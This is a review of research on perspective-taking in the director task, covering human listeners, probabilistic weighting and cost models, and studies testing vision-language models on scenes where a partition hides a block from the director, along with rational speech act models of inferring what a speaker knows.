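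Brilmayer and colleagues know of only two earlier EEG studies of the director task, and the two seem to disagree. Sikos, Tomlinson and colleagues (2018), in *What do you know?*, used instructions such as "move the brontosaurus with boots", with a second brontosaurus on the screen. When the speaker could also see the second brontosaurus, listeners showed a brain response associated with ambiguity. They did not when it was hidden from the speaker, which suggests that they weren't treating it as a real candidate. Richter and colleagues used candles of three sizes and found that a competing candle hidden from the speaker led to slower responses, more looks at that candle and a larger late positive wave, which they took as a sign of difficulty.

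Part of the explanation may be how well the hidden object fitted the words. Richter and colleagues' hidden candle was the smallest or the largest, so it fitted better than the right one did. The second brontosaurus was at best an equal match until the word "boots" ruled it out.

### When the two views conflict

In most of these experiments, the speaker knows less than the listener. Barr, Sirniö and colleagues (2025), in *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension*, tested what happens when the two views are incompatible. Speaker and listener looked at the same screen, and the speaker prepared a description of one of the pictures, such as "the large candle". She then turned away, and one picture changed into something else before she spoke.

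The change could add or remove a pair of objects that differed in size, so the researchers could decide separately whether "large" would be enough to identify the target from the speaker's view and from the listener's. With a hidden box, it is hard to arrange for "large" to be enough for the listener but not for the speaker.

The weighting formula predicts that listeners should be fastest when both views contain one size pair, slower when the views differ, and slowest when both contain two. If the target's probability at the adjective is 1 in a view with one pair and 0.5 in a view with two, then at $w = 0.5$ the listener's totals for these cases are 1, 0.75 and 0.5.

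Instead, listeners settled on the target early only when the adjective was enough to identify it from both views. In the first experiment, they were even slower when the views conflicted than when the adjective was not enough from either view. No value of $w$ can produce that result, because a weighted average always lies between the two numbers being averaged. As Barr and colleagues acknowledge, a weakness of the first experiment is that the trials with conflicting views also required more memory and interrupted the pair's joint attention. In the second experiment, the speaker turned away on every trial.

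The researchers suggest that listeners facing a conflict either stop drawing inferences from the adjective or can't use two incompatible views at once. The first would be sensible, since the noun follows within a fraction of a second and shows which object is meant. Either way, the weighting model seems to describe cases of hidden objects better than outright conflicts.

### What it costs to take the speaker's view

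The weighting model also doesn't explain why a listener would use one weight and not another, which Ryskin, Stevenson and Heller (2020), in *Probabilistic weighting of perspectives in dyadic communication*, call an open question. Hawkins and colleagues propose that people trade accuracy against effort. Each person chooses the weight that maximises

$$U(w) = \text{expected chance that the listener picks the right object} - \beta w$$

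where $\beta$ is the cost of relying entirely on the other person's view. If $\beta$ is 0.1, doing so is worth it only if it raises the chance of success by more than ten percentage points over ignoring that view.

The speaker also has a weight, which sets how far she allows for objects that only the listener can see. Suppose she wants him to take a blue checked star, the only star she can see. Behind a curtain, where only he can see it, is another object, drawn at random from the 64 combinations of four shapes, four colours and four textures. If he always took her view, "the star" would be enough. If he went entirely by his own view, he would choose wrongly half the time when the hidden object also fitted her description. That object has a 1/4 chance of fitting "the star", 1/16 of fitting "the blue star" and 1/64 of fitting "the blue checked star", so the extra words would cut the risk of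 a mistake from 12.5% to about 3% and then to less than 1%.

How much effort one person should make therefore depends on how much the other makes. Neither knows the other's weight, and in Hawkins and colleagues' simulations each treats every value as equally likely. When there is no penalty for perspective-taking, more of it is always better. When the penalty is $\beta = 0.1$, the best weight is 0.33 for the speaker and 0.55 for the listener, and the listener's best weight falls if the penalty increases further.

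The speaker's figure reflects the points at which her wording changes. As her weight increases, she switches from "the square" to "the blue square" at 0.235 and to "the blue checked square" at 0.325. She then has no features left to mention, so a higher weight would take more effort without changing what she says. The exact values depend on the objects and on assumptions such as effort rising linearly with weight. A partial weight can be the best choice in other settings too, so a listener who uses one isn't necessarily doing anything wrong.

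### Speakers who allow for what they can't see

The first experiment tested whether speakers say more when the listener may see something the speaker can't. In 83 pairs of people recruited online, the speaker typed a description of an object in a three-by-three grid and the listener clicked on it. On half the trials, curtains hid two cells from the speaker but not from the listener.

When the target was the only object of its shape in view, speakers used 1.25 more words on average if there were curtains. They mostly added the texture and, less often, the colour, though the shape alone would have identified the object among those they could see. With no curtains, speakers added only 0.56 words when another visible object had the same shape. They evidently did more to distinguish the target from objects that might be behind the curtains than from a similar object they could see.

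The fitted weight, however, was near 1, not the partial value the cost model was meant to explain. A model that fixed the speaker's weight at 1 did better than one that let it vary. Hawkins and colleagues suggest the task was so easy that perspective-taking took almost no effort. They also tested 72 listeners on the same kind of grid with a computer program as the speaker. The program gave ambiguous instructions, such as "the square" when a second square was visible only to the listener. Listeners made errors on 4.9% of these trials, no more than on ordinary ones.

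An easy task would explain both results, but the researchers offered this explanation after seeing the data and did not measure $\beta$ separately. Without that measurement, they could fit the model to a high weight by assuming the task takes little effort, or to a low weight by assuming it takes a lot.

### Scripted and free speakers

The second experiment reused the objects from the 2003 bag study, such as the cassette and the roll of tape, in a larger grid with five cells hidden from the speaker. About half of the 116 pairs were in the scripted condition, in which the original wording appeared in the speaker's chat box on the critical trials. In the other pairs, speakers could write anything except a description based only on an object's position.

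Listeners tried to move the hidden object on 51% of critical trials with scripted speakers and on 20% with speakers who spoke freely. Listeners with scripted speakers, but not those with free speakers, also kept the mouse over the hidden cell longer when it held a competitor, even on trials they got right.

Sixteen judges then rated how well each phrase fitted the right object and the hidden one. The scripted phrases fitted the hidden object at least as well as the right one. Free speakers didn't know what was hidden, but they wrote phrases like "the clear audio cassette tape", which fitted the right object much better. They couldn't always guess which detail would distinguish the two objects, though. Most of their listeners' errors came from three of the eight sets of objects, and the worst set had two brushes so alike that hardly any extra detail would have told them apart.

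Errors also fell with practice, from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth, with both conditions combined. The model predicts such a drop when a speaker is less helpful than the listener expected. The listener infers from her short phrases that she is making little effort, and compensates by giving more weight to her view.

### Failure or reasonable reliance

In an earlier report on scripted and free speakers, Hawkins and Goodman argued that the apparent failures of theory of mind "are in fact successes", because listeners expect a cooperative speaker to allow for what she can't see and make errors when the experimenter's script breaks that expectation. Hawkins and colleagues write more cautiously that the errors are not necessarily failures of theory of mind, but that the results don't mean listeners are justified in ignoring the speaker's view altogether.

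The gap between 51% and 20% is weaker support for this than it looks. Clearer phrases should reduce errors even for a listener who never considers the speaker's view, because "the clear audio cassette tape" doesn't describe a roll of tape. The better a phrase fitted the right object compared with the hidden one, the fewer errors listeners made (a strong correlation of −0.81). But the judges rated the phrases while looking at the whole grid, as the listener sees it, so an egocentric listener would produce the same correlation.

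The drop from 43% to 30% would be better evidence, since a listener with a fixed bias can't change the weight he gives the speaker's view as he learns about his partner. But after each error, the program alerted both people, put the object back and had them try again. Listeners may have learned from this to avoid the hidden cells, without concluding anything about how hard the speaker was trying.

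Other results from the director task don't fit easily with the idea of reasonable reliance. In the 2003 study, listeners made just as many errors when they thought the director was wrong about what was in the bag, and a listener can hardly count on her to rule out a roll of tape that she believes is something else. Wang and colleagues removed most of the errors with a single worked example. If listeners had made those errors because using the speaker's view took too much effort, it isn't obvious why one example would have made it so much easier. They may instead have learned from the example that this director wouldn't be clear.

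The disagreement with Keysar is smaller than the word "successes" implies. Keysar and his colleagues also thought it sensible for listeners to start from their own view. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody could work out the best weight from scratch in every conversation, and they suppose that people learn it over years of talking to others. Both sides can agree that an egocentric error often comes from a good habit, but they disagree about whether listeners adjust that habit when a particular speaker or situation calls for it.

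Listeners have reason to take the speaker's view into account, because they can prevent some mistakes that she can't. The speaker can only guess what is behind the curtain, while the listener knows what is there and that she can't see it. Preventing mistakes also matters more in some situations than in others. In the formula, making success ten times as valuable has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so a listener handling medicines should give the speaker's view more weight than one moving candles. Neither experiment varied the stakes.

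An experiment could separate the two positions by keeping the critical phrase the same, such as "the tape", and varying only how detailed the speaker had been before it, without telling listeners when they made errors. If listeners adjust to their partner, they should make fewer mistakes after a terse speaker than after a thorough one. The scripted condition may have come close to this by accident. Its speakers wrote their own messages on about half of the ordinary trials, with phrases as specific as "the red over ear headphones" for the only pair in view, and Hawkins and colleagues think this may have led listeners to expect more detail than the script gave.

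## Language and vision models following a director

Researchers have begun to use vision-language models, AI models that take images as well as text, as listeners in the director task. Someone may ask such a model to find an object when the speaker and the model have different views of a scene, so it matters whether the model takes "the largest block" to mean the largest one the speaker can see. Models are easier to test than people in that a researcher can show a model the same scene hundreds of times, change a single line of the instructions and measure the effect.

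### From shelves to a drawn table

In the simplest version for models, a computer program draws a table with three or four blocks of different sizes. The director is a figure on the far side, and an upright partition hides one block from the director but not from the model. When the director asks for "the largest block", the hidden block is the largest in the picture. A listener who allows for the director's view picks the largest block the director can see, while a listener who doesn't picks the hidden one, the same egocentric error as in the candle experiment.

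The model gets the picture with written instructions and replies with the colour or number of a block instead of moving it. Researchers score the model's report of which blocks the director can see separately from its choice of a block to move. Together, the two scores help show whether the model misjudged the director's view or failed to use it.

A model has only the picture and the researchers' text, whereas Keysar and colleagues' participants first played a practice round as the director.

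### Right about the view, wrong about the block

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, tested nine models on 12 scenes, with three trials for each. They used three separate prompts. One asked only which blocks the director could see, another asked only which block to move, and the last asked for the report and then the choice. These are the numbers of scenes each model got right:

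| Model | Report | Choice, asked alone | Choice, after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine | 71.3% | 12.0% | 59.3% |

When the researchers asked only for a choice, the models picked the hidden block 77.8% of the time and the correct block 12.0% of the time. Gemini 3.0 Pro made almost all of the correct choices, and the other eight models together got only 1 scene right out of 96. Asking for the report first raised the average to 59.3%, but it helped some models far more than others. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a correct report in 11 scenes when asked only for the report, but asking for it before the choice raised its number of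 correct choices only from one to two.

Zhang and colleagues ran two sets of control scenes to check whether the models had failed because they couldn't tell which block was largest or didn't understand the instruction. They tested seven of the models, leaving out Kimi and Qwen because those two were slow. In one set they removed the partition, and in the other they kept it but moved the director to the model's side of the table, where the partition didn't block the director's view. The correct answer in both sets was the largest or smallest block in the picture, and each of the seven models picked it in at least 11 of 12 scenes.

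These controls rule out poor visual perception, but a model can pass both by always going by its own view. They are more informative about Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could have solved the original scenes by ignoring whichever block stood in front of the partition, much like the selective-attention shortcut Rubio-Fernández describes in people. That shortcut would have led to the wrong block when the director was on the near side. Gemini got all 12 of those scenes right, so it must have taken some account of where the director stood.

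The researchers also added a fourth block, because a model with limited working memory should do worse with more to keep track of. Accuracy barely changed, and they conclude that a model either uses the director's view or doesn't. But six of the seven models already got nothing right with three blocks in this comparison, so their accuracy could not fall.

Zhang and colleagues compare the models with people by subtracting the score for choices from the score for reports. The models' gap is 59.3 percentage points (coincidentally the same figure as their accuracy after a report). Published gaps are about 44 points for adults and 59 to 72 for children and adolescents, so the models look more like children. The comparison is rough because a model can also have a small gap if its reports are poor. Kimi K2.6's gap is within two points of the adult figure because it got only five reports and no choices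 right.

### The same gap in short stories

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, had already found a similar gap with text alone. They used language models to help write 1,147 two-sentence stories in which someone lacks a key fact. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, but the chips inside are mouldy. The researchers asked models whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Mary isn't giving anyone a command, but the questions test working out what someone knows separately from using that to predict and judge their actions.

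Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. These are the percentages correct for five of the 21 models:

| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Reasoning step by step helped GPT-4o only a little, raising its accuracy at predicting behaviour from 49.5% to 62.8%. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and her neighbour sees her carrying it. GPT-4o reasoned about the danger of the snake and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control, without considering that the neighbour can't see into the box. When Gu and colleagues instead included in the prompt the model's own answer about what the person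 knew, accuracy rose to 82.8% for GPT-4o and 96.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the models could evidently use the belief once it was stated.

The scores for "Was it reasonable?" are harder to interpret. Guessing would be right half the time, so GPT-4o's score of 15.3% means that it was consistently answering on some other basis. "Reasonable" can mean sensible given what Mary knew, or a good idea given the facts, and buying mouldy chips can be reasonable only in the first sense. The question of what Mary will do next doesn't have this ambiguity, so the predictions are better evidence that a model failed to apply what it had inferred. All the models are now old, and even GPT-5 is older than any of the GPT models in the next experiment.

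### When asking makes the choice worse

So far, getting a model to state the other person's view has helped it, but Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*. If researchers always ask a model to report the director's view before it chooses, they never learn what it would have chosen without the report. Guo and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except that only one asked about the director's view.

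They used 160 scenes in which the partition hid the largest block, and collected five replies per scene, or 800 for each model and prompt. The blocks had numbers painted on them. The ten models were seven of OpenAI's GPT models, Grok 4.6 and two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer-30B. All ten reasoned before answering, at a medium setting.

The request came in two wordings. In the "move" wording, the director says "move the largest block", and the model has to answer, "Which number will you move?" In the "mean" wording, the director says "the largest block", and the model has to say which number the director means.

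With the "move" wording, the models chose the hidden block in these percentages of replies:

| Model | Without the question about the director's view | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 91.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8 | 82.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9 | 41.8 |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8 | 20.4 |
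| Grok 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

When asked what the director could see, the six GPT models in the table chose a block hidden from the director more often, by 12 to 88 percentage points. In about nine replies out of ten, the models listed exactly the blocks the director could see. Without the question, GPT-5.6 Terra chose the right block in 90.8% of replies, so a researcher who had run only the version with the question would have wrongly concluded that Terra almost never uses its understanding of the director's view.

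The seventh GPT model, GPT-6 Astra, chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies (0.25%). The researchers tested it only with the question, so its rate without the question is unknown, but the question can't have raised the rate by more than 0.25 percentage points.

The question had no comparable effect with the "mean" wording. Among the three GPT models given both wordings side by side, it raised hidden-block choices by at most 3.6 points with "mean" and by 49 to 88 points with "move". The question can't simply have drawn the models' attention to the hidden block, because that would have caused a large increase with both wordings.

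Guo and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- Any extra question might distract a model. Asking how many blocks were on the table changed the rate by at most 5.4 points on the five GPT models that got this question.
- Having the director's view in the prompt might be enough. When the researchers stated which blocks the director could see instead of asking, hidden-block choices rose on only one of four models, GPT-6 Sol, by 20.8 points.
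- The order might matter. On three GPT models the rate still rose when the question came after the request, by 19 to 63 points, or in an earlier message of its own, by 28 to 95.
- "Largest" might mean the largest painted number. The effect was just as clear in scenes where the hidden block didn't have the largest number.

### Two ways to read the request

Guo and colleagues prefer an explanation from survey research. When an interviewer introduces two questions together, the first about people's relationships and the second about their lives as a whole, people tend to leave their relationships out of the second answer because they have already covered them. Likewise, a model that has just answered a question about the director's view may take "Which number will you move?" to be about something new, its own view. With the "mean" wording, both questions are plainly about the director.

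Results from rewording the request support this. Asking "Which number does the director want you to move?" cut hidden-block choices by 12 to 76 percentage points on the six GPT models. Asking "Which number is on the block that you will move?" raised them on four of the six, by up to 31 percentage points. With the first rewording, the two Luna models still chose the hidden block in 44% and 63% of replies.

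The two open-weight models also return the reasoning they write before they answer. Guo and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra classify this reasoning, and two people who didn't know the hypothesis checked a sample of 36 traces. One agreed with Astra about how the model had interpreted the request in all 36, and the other agreed in 34. With the question about the director's view, Qwen took "the largest block" to mean the largest in its own view in 39% of its reasoning traces. It did so in 12% without the question, and in one trace in 800 with the "mean" wording.

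The question also changed the kind of error Qwen made. Without the question, Qwen chose the hidden block 199 times, and in 114 of these it wrongly assumed in its written reasoning that the director could see the block. With the question, it chose the hidden block 334 times, and in 318 of these it wrote that the director could not see the block. So the question removed most of Qwen's mistakes about what the director could see, but Qwen then ignored the director's view more often. This is the clearest evidence for the researchers' explanation, though it comes from one model, and a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

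Another of their experiments fits the survey account less well. They replaced the question about what the director can see with one about what the director knows is on the table. The model still answered a question about the director before one about its own move, so the survey account would seem to predict much the same errors. Instead, GPT-5.6 Terra's hidden-block choices fell from 92.1% to 6.1%. Perhaps Terra's earlier answers reflected an assumption that the director might know of a block without being able to see it, since people often know about things they can't see, and the new question changed that assumption. Guo and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out for Terra, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their account fits GPT-6 Sol and the two Luna models better. Even when these three left the hidden block out of what the director knows, they then chose it in 36% to 47% of replies.

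### Telling the model what the director knows

The base prompt gave a rule for what the director could see, but nothing about what the director knew or was referring to. Guo and colleagues therefore added a sentence stating that the director doesn't know about blocks the director can't see, so the director's words refer only to blocks the director can see. Before the addition, each of the six GPT models gave a correct report but chose the hidden block in 11% to 83% of its replies. The models given the added sentence each did so in fewer than 1% of replies.

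The six GPT models chose the right block in 53% to 96% of replies, and in most of their remaining errors they picked a visible block with the largest painted number. Muse Glimmer-30B still picked the hidden block in 18.1% of replies, always after listing it as one the director could see. It evidently failed to work out the director's view, and telling it what the words refer to would not fix that.

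The researchers tested the two halves of the sentence separately. The half with the rule that the words refer only to visible blocks could give the answer away, because a listener who has the rule no longer has to infer anything about the director. People also make fewer errors when they follow a rule than when they follow a speaker. The half about the director's knowledge leaves the listener to work out what follows for the words. On its own, it cut the rate of replies that gave a correct report but chose a hidden block from 81.6% to 0.4% on Terra, from 50.0% to 0.8% on GPT-6 Sol, and to zero on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell from around 75% to 16.3% on GPT-5.6 Luna and to 6.1% on GPT-6 Luna. Part of GPT-6 Luna's improvement may not be due to the information about the director, since an irrelevant sentence about how a program drew the picture also lowered its rate by 13.3 points.

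Most of these models can therefore draw the inference once they have the premise, unlike Wang and colleagues' participants, who had the same premise but often failed to apply it without a worked example.

### Hidden objects and left-right reversal

Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, told models from the start that the user stands behind a grid of 16 cells, has never seen it before and doesn't know where the items are. Some cells have opaque backs that block the user's view. The user asks for an item such as "the smallest star", or for the leftmost or rightmost one "from my point of view". For the second kind of request, the model must swap left and right because the user is facing it.

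The four models were all from OpenAI, and the newest dates from April 2025, so their scores are no guide to what current models can do. These are the estimated percentages of correct answers, with hidden objects and left-right reversal tested separately:

| Model | No matching object hidden | Matching object hidden | "Topmost" or "bottommost" | "Leftmost" or "rightmost", from the user's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
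| o3 | 98 | 59 | 97 | 97 |
| o4-mini | 93 | 50 | 94 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 20 | 62 | 29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74 | 20 | 63 | 1 |

The model o3 swapped left and right almost perfectly but did much worse with hidden objects, so doing well at one part of taking someone's view doesn't ensure doing well at another. Prunty and colleagues also presented each grid as text, with a label on every blocked cell. Average accuracy across the four models still fell from 95% to 42% when a matching object was hidden, so errors in reading the images don't explain the difficulty.

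The success with left and right may not mean that the models can work out how a scene looks from any angle. In a separate task, the models saw a person from above with a number or letter on the floor, and had to work out how it looked to the person, since a 6 looks like a 9 from the other side. The best model, o3, was right 60% of the time when the person faced roughly the same way as the viewer and 72% when the person faced roughly the opposite way, but only 33% to 37% at angles in between. The researchers suspect that o3 flips the scene whenever someone stands opposite and can't rotate it to other angles. The director task doesn't test those angles, because the director always stands opposite.

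### The model or the prompt

Two of these studies include GPT-5.5, and asking it for the report first seems to have opposite effects. In Zhang and colleagues' scenes, its correct choices rose from 0 of 12 to 10 of 12. In Guo and colleagues' scenes, its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 79.9%. Its accuracy is therefore similar in the two studies when it is asked for the report first (83% and 80%), and the large difference is in how it does without being asked.

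Reasoning may explain this reversal. Zhang and colleagues asked for the choice without step-by-step reasoning, so a question about the director's view could have prompted a model to work that view out. Guo and colleagues' models reasoned anyway, so the question would have helped them less, and it could still mislead them about what the request meant. This is only a conjecture. The two studies also differ in their scenes, labels and wording, and Guo and colleagues say that their data don't show which difference reverses the effect. Running the paired prompts on one set of scenes, with reasoning switched on and off, could test the conjecture.

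If reasoning is the cause, the zeros in the first study reflect a failure to use the director's view rather than a lack of ability, at least for a model like GPT-5.5 that does well when it can reason before answering. Lack of ability better explains the results of models that often get the report itself wrong, such as Kimi K2.6 and Muse Glimmer-30B. The older o3 probably failed to use the view, because it missed about four in ten targets with a hidden competitor even though its instructions made the user's ignorance clear.

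Much of the newer GPT models' error is due to the prompt. "Which number will you move?" is an odd question for someone following a request, and a director might well know about a block on the far side of a partition. But the prompt doesn't explain every error, because a listener who has just left the hidden block out of what the director knows has no good reason to think the director means it. Three of the GPT models still chose that block in more than a third of the replies where they had left it out.

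People don't usually ask an assistant what they themselves can see before asking it for the largest block, so the results without that question are closer to ordinary use. In those results, five of the six GPT models chose the hidden block in 2% to 7% of replies. Based on Guo and colleagues' evidence, a developer who adds the question as a safeguard, to make the assistant write down what the user can see before it acts, could find that it backfires. It would be safer to tell the assistant what the user doesn't know.

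## Inferring from the words what the speaker knows

In the director task, the listener knows which slots are closed on the speaker's side. In ordinary life, he often has to infer from her words what she can see. *Quantitative mental state attributions in language understanding* (Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez, 2021) gives the example of a friend who asks for "the cup" when two cups are in view. She probably has one of them in mind and hasn't noticed the other, or she would have asked for "a cup". If she asks for "the big cup", she probably knows there is a smaller one.

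The listener needs to know what the speaker sees to interpret her words, but he needs those words to find out. A perspective weight doesn't help, because it measures how much he relies on her view, not what that view is.

### Two mugs and one phrase

The way out is to infer both things together. The basic rational speech act model treats the set of objects the speaker has in mind as fixed. If the listener doesn't know that set, he can treat it as a second unknown. Let $g$ be the speaker's goal, $b$ what she believes and $u$ her words:

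$$P(g, b \mid u) \propto P(u \mid g, b)\, P(g, b)$$

The listener considers each combination of goal and belief the speaker might have, and estimates how likely that combination was before she spoke and how likely she would be to say those words if she had that goal and belief.

Suppose a kitchen holds a blue mug and a red mug, and a woman in the next room says, "Bring me the mug." The listener thinks there is a 0.6 chance that she knows about both mugs, a 0.3 chance that she knows only about the blue one and a 0.1 chance that she knows only about the red one. If she knows about both, she is equally likely to want either. Someone who knows about both mugs would rarely say just "the mug", so he puts the chance of that at 0.1. Someone who knows about only one would usually say it, but people sometimes mention a color unnecessarily, so he puts that chance at 0.8.

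| She knows about | She wants | Before she speaks | Chance of "the mug" | Product | After she speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Blue | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Both | Red | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Only blue | Blue | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Only red | Red | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The products add up to 0.38, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The chance that she wants the blue mug is 0.08 + 0.63, or about 0.71, up from 0.6 before she spoke. He therefore learned only a little about which mug to bring, but much more about what she knows, because the chance that she knows about both mugs fell from 0.6 to 0.16.

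A listener who assumes that she knows about both mugs would use only the top two rows. He would give each mug a probability of 0.5 and might conclude that she doesn't mind which one she gets. Choosing at random, he would be right half the time, while the listener who infers her knowledge brings the blue mug and is right about 71% of the time.

If she had said "the blue mug", the listener would know which mug she meant and would also learn something about what she knows. In the same example, the chance that she says "the blue mug" is 0.9 if she knows about both mugs and wants the blue one, and 0.2 if she knows only about the blue one. Hearing those words would therefore raise the probability that she knows about both from 0.6 to 0.82.

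The inference depends on the column with the chances of "the mug", which is the listener's model of the speaker. If this woman is careless and says "the mug" half the time even when she knows about both, the phrase is only weak evidence that she doesn't know about both. The chance that she knows about both then falls only to 0.48, and the chance that she wants the blue one is 0.63.

### Guessing a speaker's blind spot

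Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez tested whether people make such inferences and how fine-grained they are. Their model is the formula above with one more unknown, the speaker's tendency to add words she doesn't need. In the first experiment, 60 people saw pairs of two-by-two grids with a colored shape in each cell and a phrase describing one shape in each grid. They knew that the speaker couldn't see one corner, which was the same in both grids. They had to work out which shapes she meant and which corner she couldn't see, and they showed how sure they were by dragging a marker towards a corner.

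If she describes a shape in the bottom row both times, her blind spot must be in the top row, because she can't describe what she can't see. Suppose she also uses a color word each time, and it rules out a similar shape in the top left corner. She would need the color only if she could see that shape, so her blind spot is probably the top right.

A rival model used only the deduction about the top row and drew no inference from the color words. Both models' predictions about which shape she meant had a correlation of 0.99 with people's judgments. For the blind spot, the correlation with people's average judgments was 0.95 for the full model and 0.56 for the rival. Individual judgments were much noisier than the averages, and their correlations were 0.59 with the full model and 0.35 with the rival.

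The tie on the shapes fits Keysar and colleagues' point that a listener's own view usually gives the right answer. Most of the phrases fitted only one shape, so people could find it without thinking about what the speaker knew.

In the second experiment, each participant heard five phrases from one speaker. The first three narrowed her blind spot down to two opposite corners. They also showed how economical she was with words, because none, one, two or all three of them included an unnecessary size word. She then asked for "the small triangle", which suggested that she could see a larger triangle in one of the two corners. Finally, she asked for "the star" when there was a star in each of those corners. Participants who had heard no unnecessary size words treated "small" as evidence of what she could see, and chose the star in the corner she had seemed to see. Those who had heard three couldn't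 tell which star she meant, and those who had heard one or two fell in between. This analysis covers 122 people, after the researchers excluded 23 who had missed unambiguous targets at least twice.

The third experiment used photographs and requests such as "Select the flower". If the picture shows a carnation and a buttercup, a speaker who asks for "the flower" probably sees only one of them. The 200 participants' judgments about what the speaker could see again correlated at 0.95 with the model's, and the object they favored matched the model's prediction in 40 of 48 displays. In a separate task used to set up the model, the researchers had estimated that speakers who see both objects still leave out a necessary color 4.7% of the time, leave out a necessary size 16.3% of the time and use too general a noun 21.7% of the time. A missing color is therefore better evidence that the speaker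 hasn't seen the other object than a general noun like "flower" is.

In the director task, by contrast, adults often fail to use a view they have been told about. Both sets of results can be right if people are good at reasoning about a speaker's knowledge once something prompts them to do it. The participants here had no time pressure, the experimenters asked them outright what the speaker could see, and they had worked through two examples of how to find the blind spot. In Wang and colleagues' study, one worked example removed most egocentric errors. Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez leave open whether people make such fine inferences in everyday conversation. Their speaker was also hypothetical, so the study shows that people reason much as the model does but doesn't test whether they would be right about what a real speaker knows.

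Real speakers vary a good deal. Pogue, Kurumada and Tanenhaus (2016), in *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences*, point out that people often say more or less than a perfectly economical speaker would. There is evidence that listeners use different models for different speakers. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* describes a 2021 study by Beltrama and Schwarz in which participants interpreted a price or a time more or less precisely depending on who was speaking.

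### Speakers who have seen only part

In the cases so far, the speaker either knew about an object or didn't. She may also have seen part of something and be unsure about the rest. Scontras and colleagues imagine someone who sees crumbs on John's plate and says that John ate some of the pizza. She hasn't looked in the box, so she doesn't know whether he ate all of it.

"Some" normally suggests "not all", because a speaker who knew that it was all would have said so. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, extended the rational speech act model to speakers who may not know. In their version, the speaker chooses words by their average value across the situations she thinks possible:

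$$P(u \mid b) \propto \exp\Big(\alpha \sum_s b(s)\, \log P_{L_0}(s \mid u)\Big)$$

Here $b(s)$ is how likely she thinks situation $s$ is, and $P_{L_0}$ is the literal listener from the basic model. If her words would be false in any situation she thinks possible, the logarithm is minus infinity and she never says them, so she won't say "all" unless she is certain it is true.

In one of their scenarios, Laura has received three letters and says on the phone that some of them have checks inside. Suppose that any number of checks from zero to three was equally likely beforehand, that she can say "none", "some" or "all", and that $\alpha$ is 1. If she has opened all three letters and found three checks, the literal listener would get the right answer from "all" every time and from "some" one time in three, so she says "some" with probability 1/4. If she has opened two letters and found two checks,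 "all" might be false and she has to say "some". Working backwards from "some" gives the listener these probabilities:

| Letters with checks | She opened all three | She opened two |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Two | 0.44 | 0.375 |
| Three | 0.11 | 0.375 |

Goodman and Stuhlmüller gave 50 people scenarios like this one, in which the speaker said she had looked at one, two or all three of the objects. Participants divided $100 among the possible numbers to show what they believed. When the speaker had looked at all three objects, they bet less on three than on two. They didn't do so when she had looked at only one or two, so "some" no longer suggested "not all".

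A second experiment with another 50 people used number words. If Laura has opened two letters and says that one has a check, the other letter she opened must be empty, so there can't be three checks. There could still be two, because she hasn't opened the third letter. People bet more on one check than on three, but not reliably more on one than on two. A simple rule such as "ignore what 'one' implies if the speaker hasn't seen everything" would not easily produce this pattern.

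Some participants didn't believe that the speaker was ignorant. They bet $35 on average that she knew the exact number after looking at two objects, perhaps because she could have learned it another way. For the main comparisons in the first experiment, the researchers dropped trials in which people's bets about her knowledge didn't clearly fit what she had said. Going by the reported statistics, this removed 39 of the 100 trials with a partly informed speaker. When they ran the model on all the trials, using each person's own bet about what the speaker knew, its correlation with the average judgments was 0.95, compared with 0.96 with those trials excluded. The judgments evidently depended on how much the participant thought she knew.

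### Reading too much into the words

The table for Laura's letters shows how much a listener can over-interpret a command if he thinks the speaker knows more than she does. Suppose Laura has opened two of the three letters and says, "Some of them have checks. Take the checks to the bank." If the listener thinks she has opened all three, he puts the probability of three checks at only 0.11, when it should be 0.375. After finding two checks, he may not open the last envelope.

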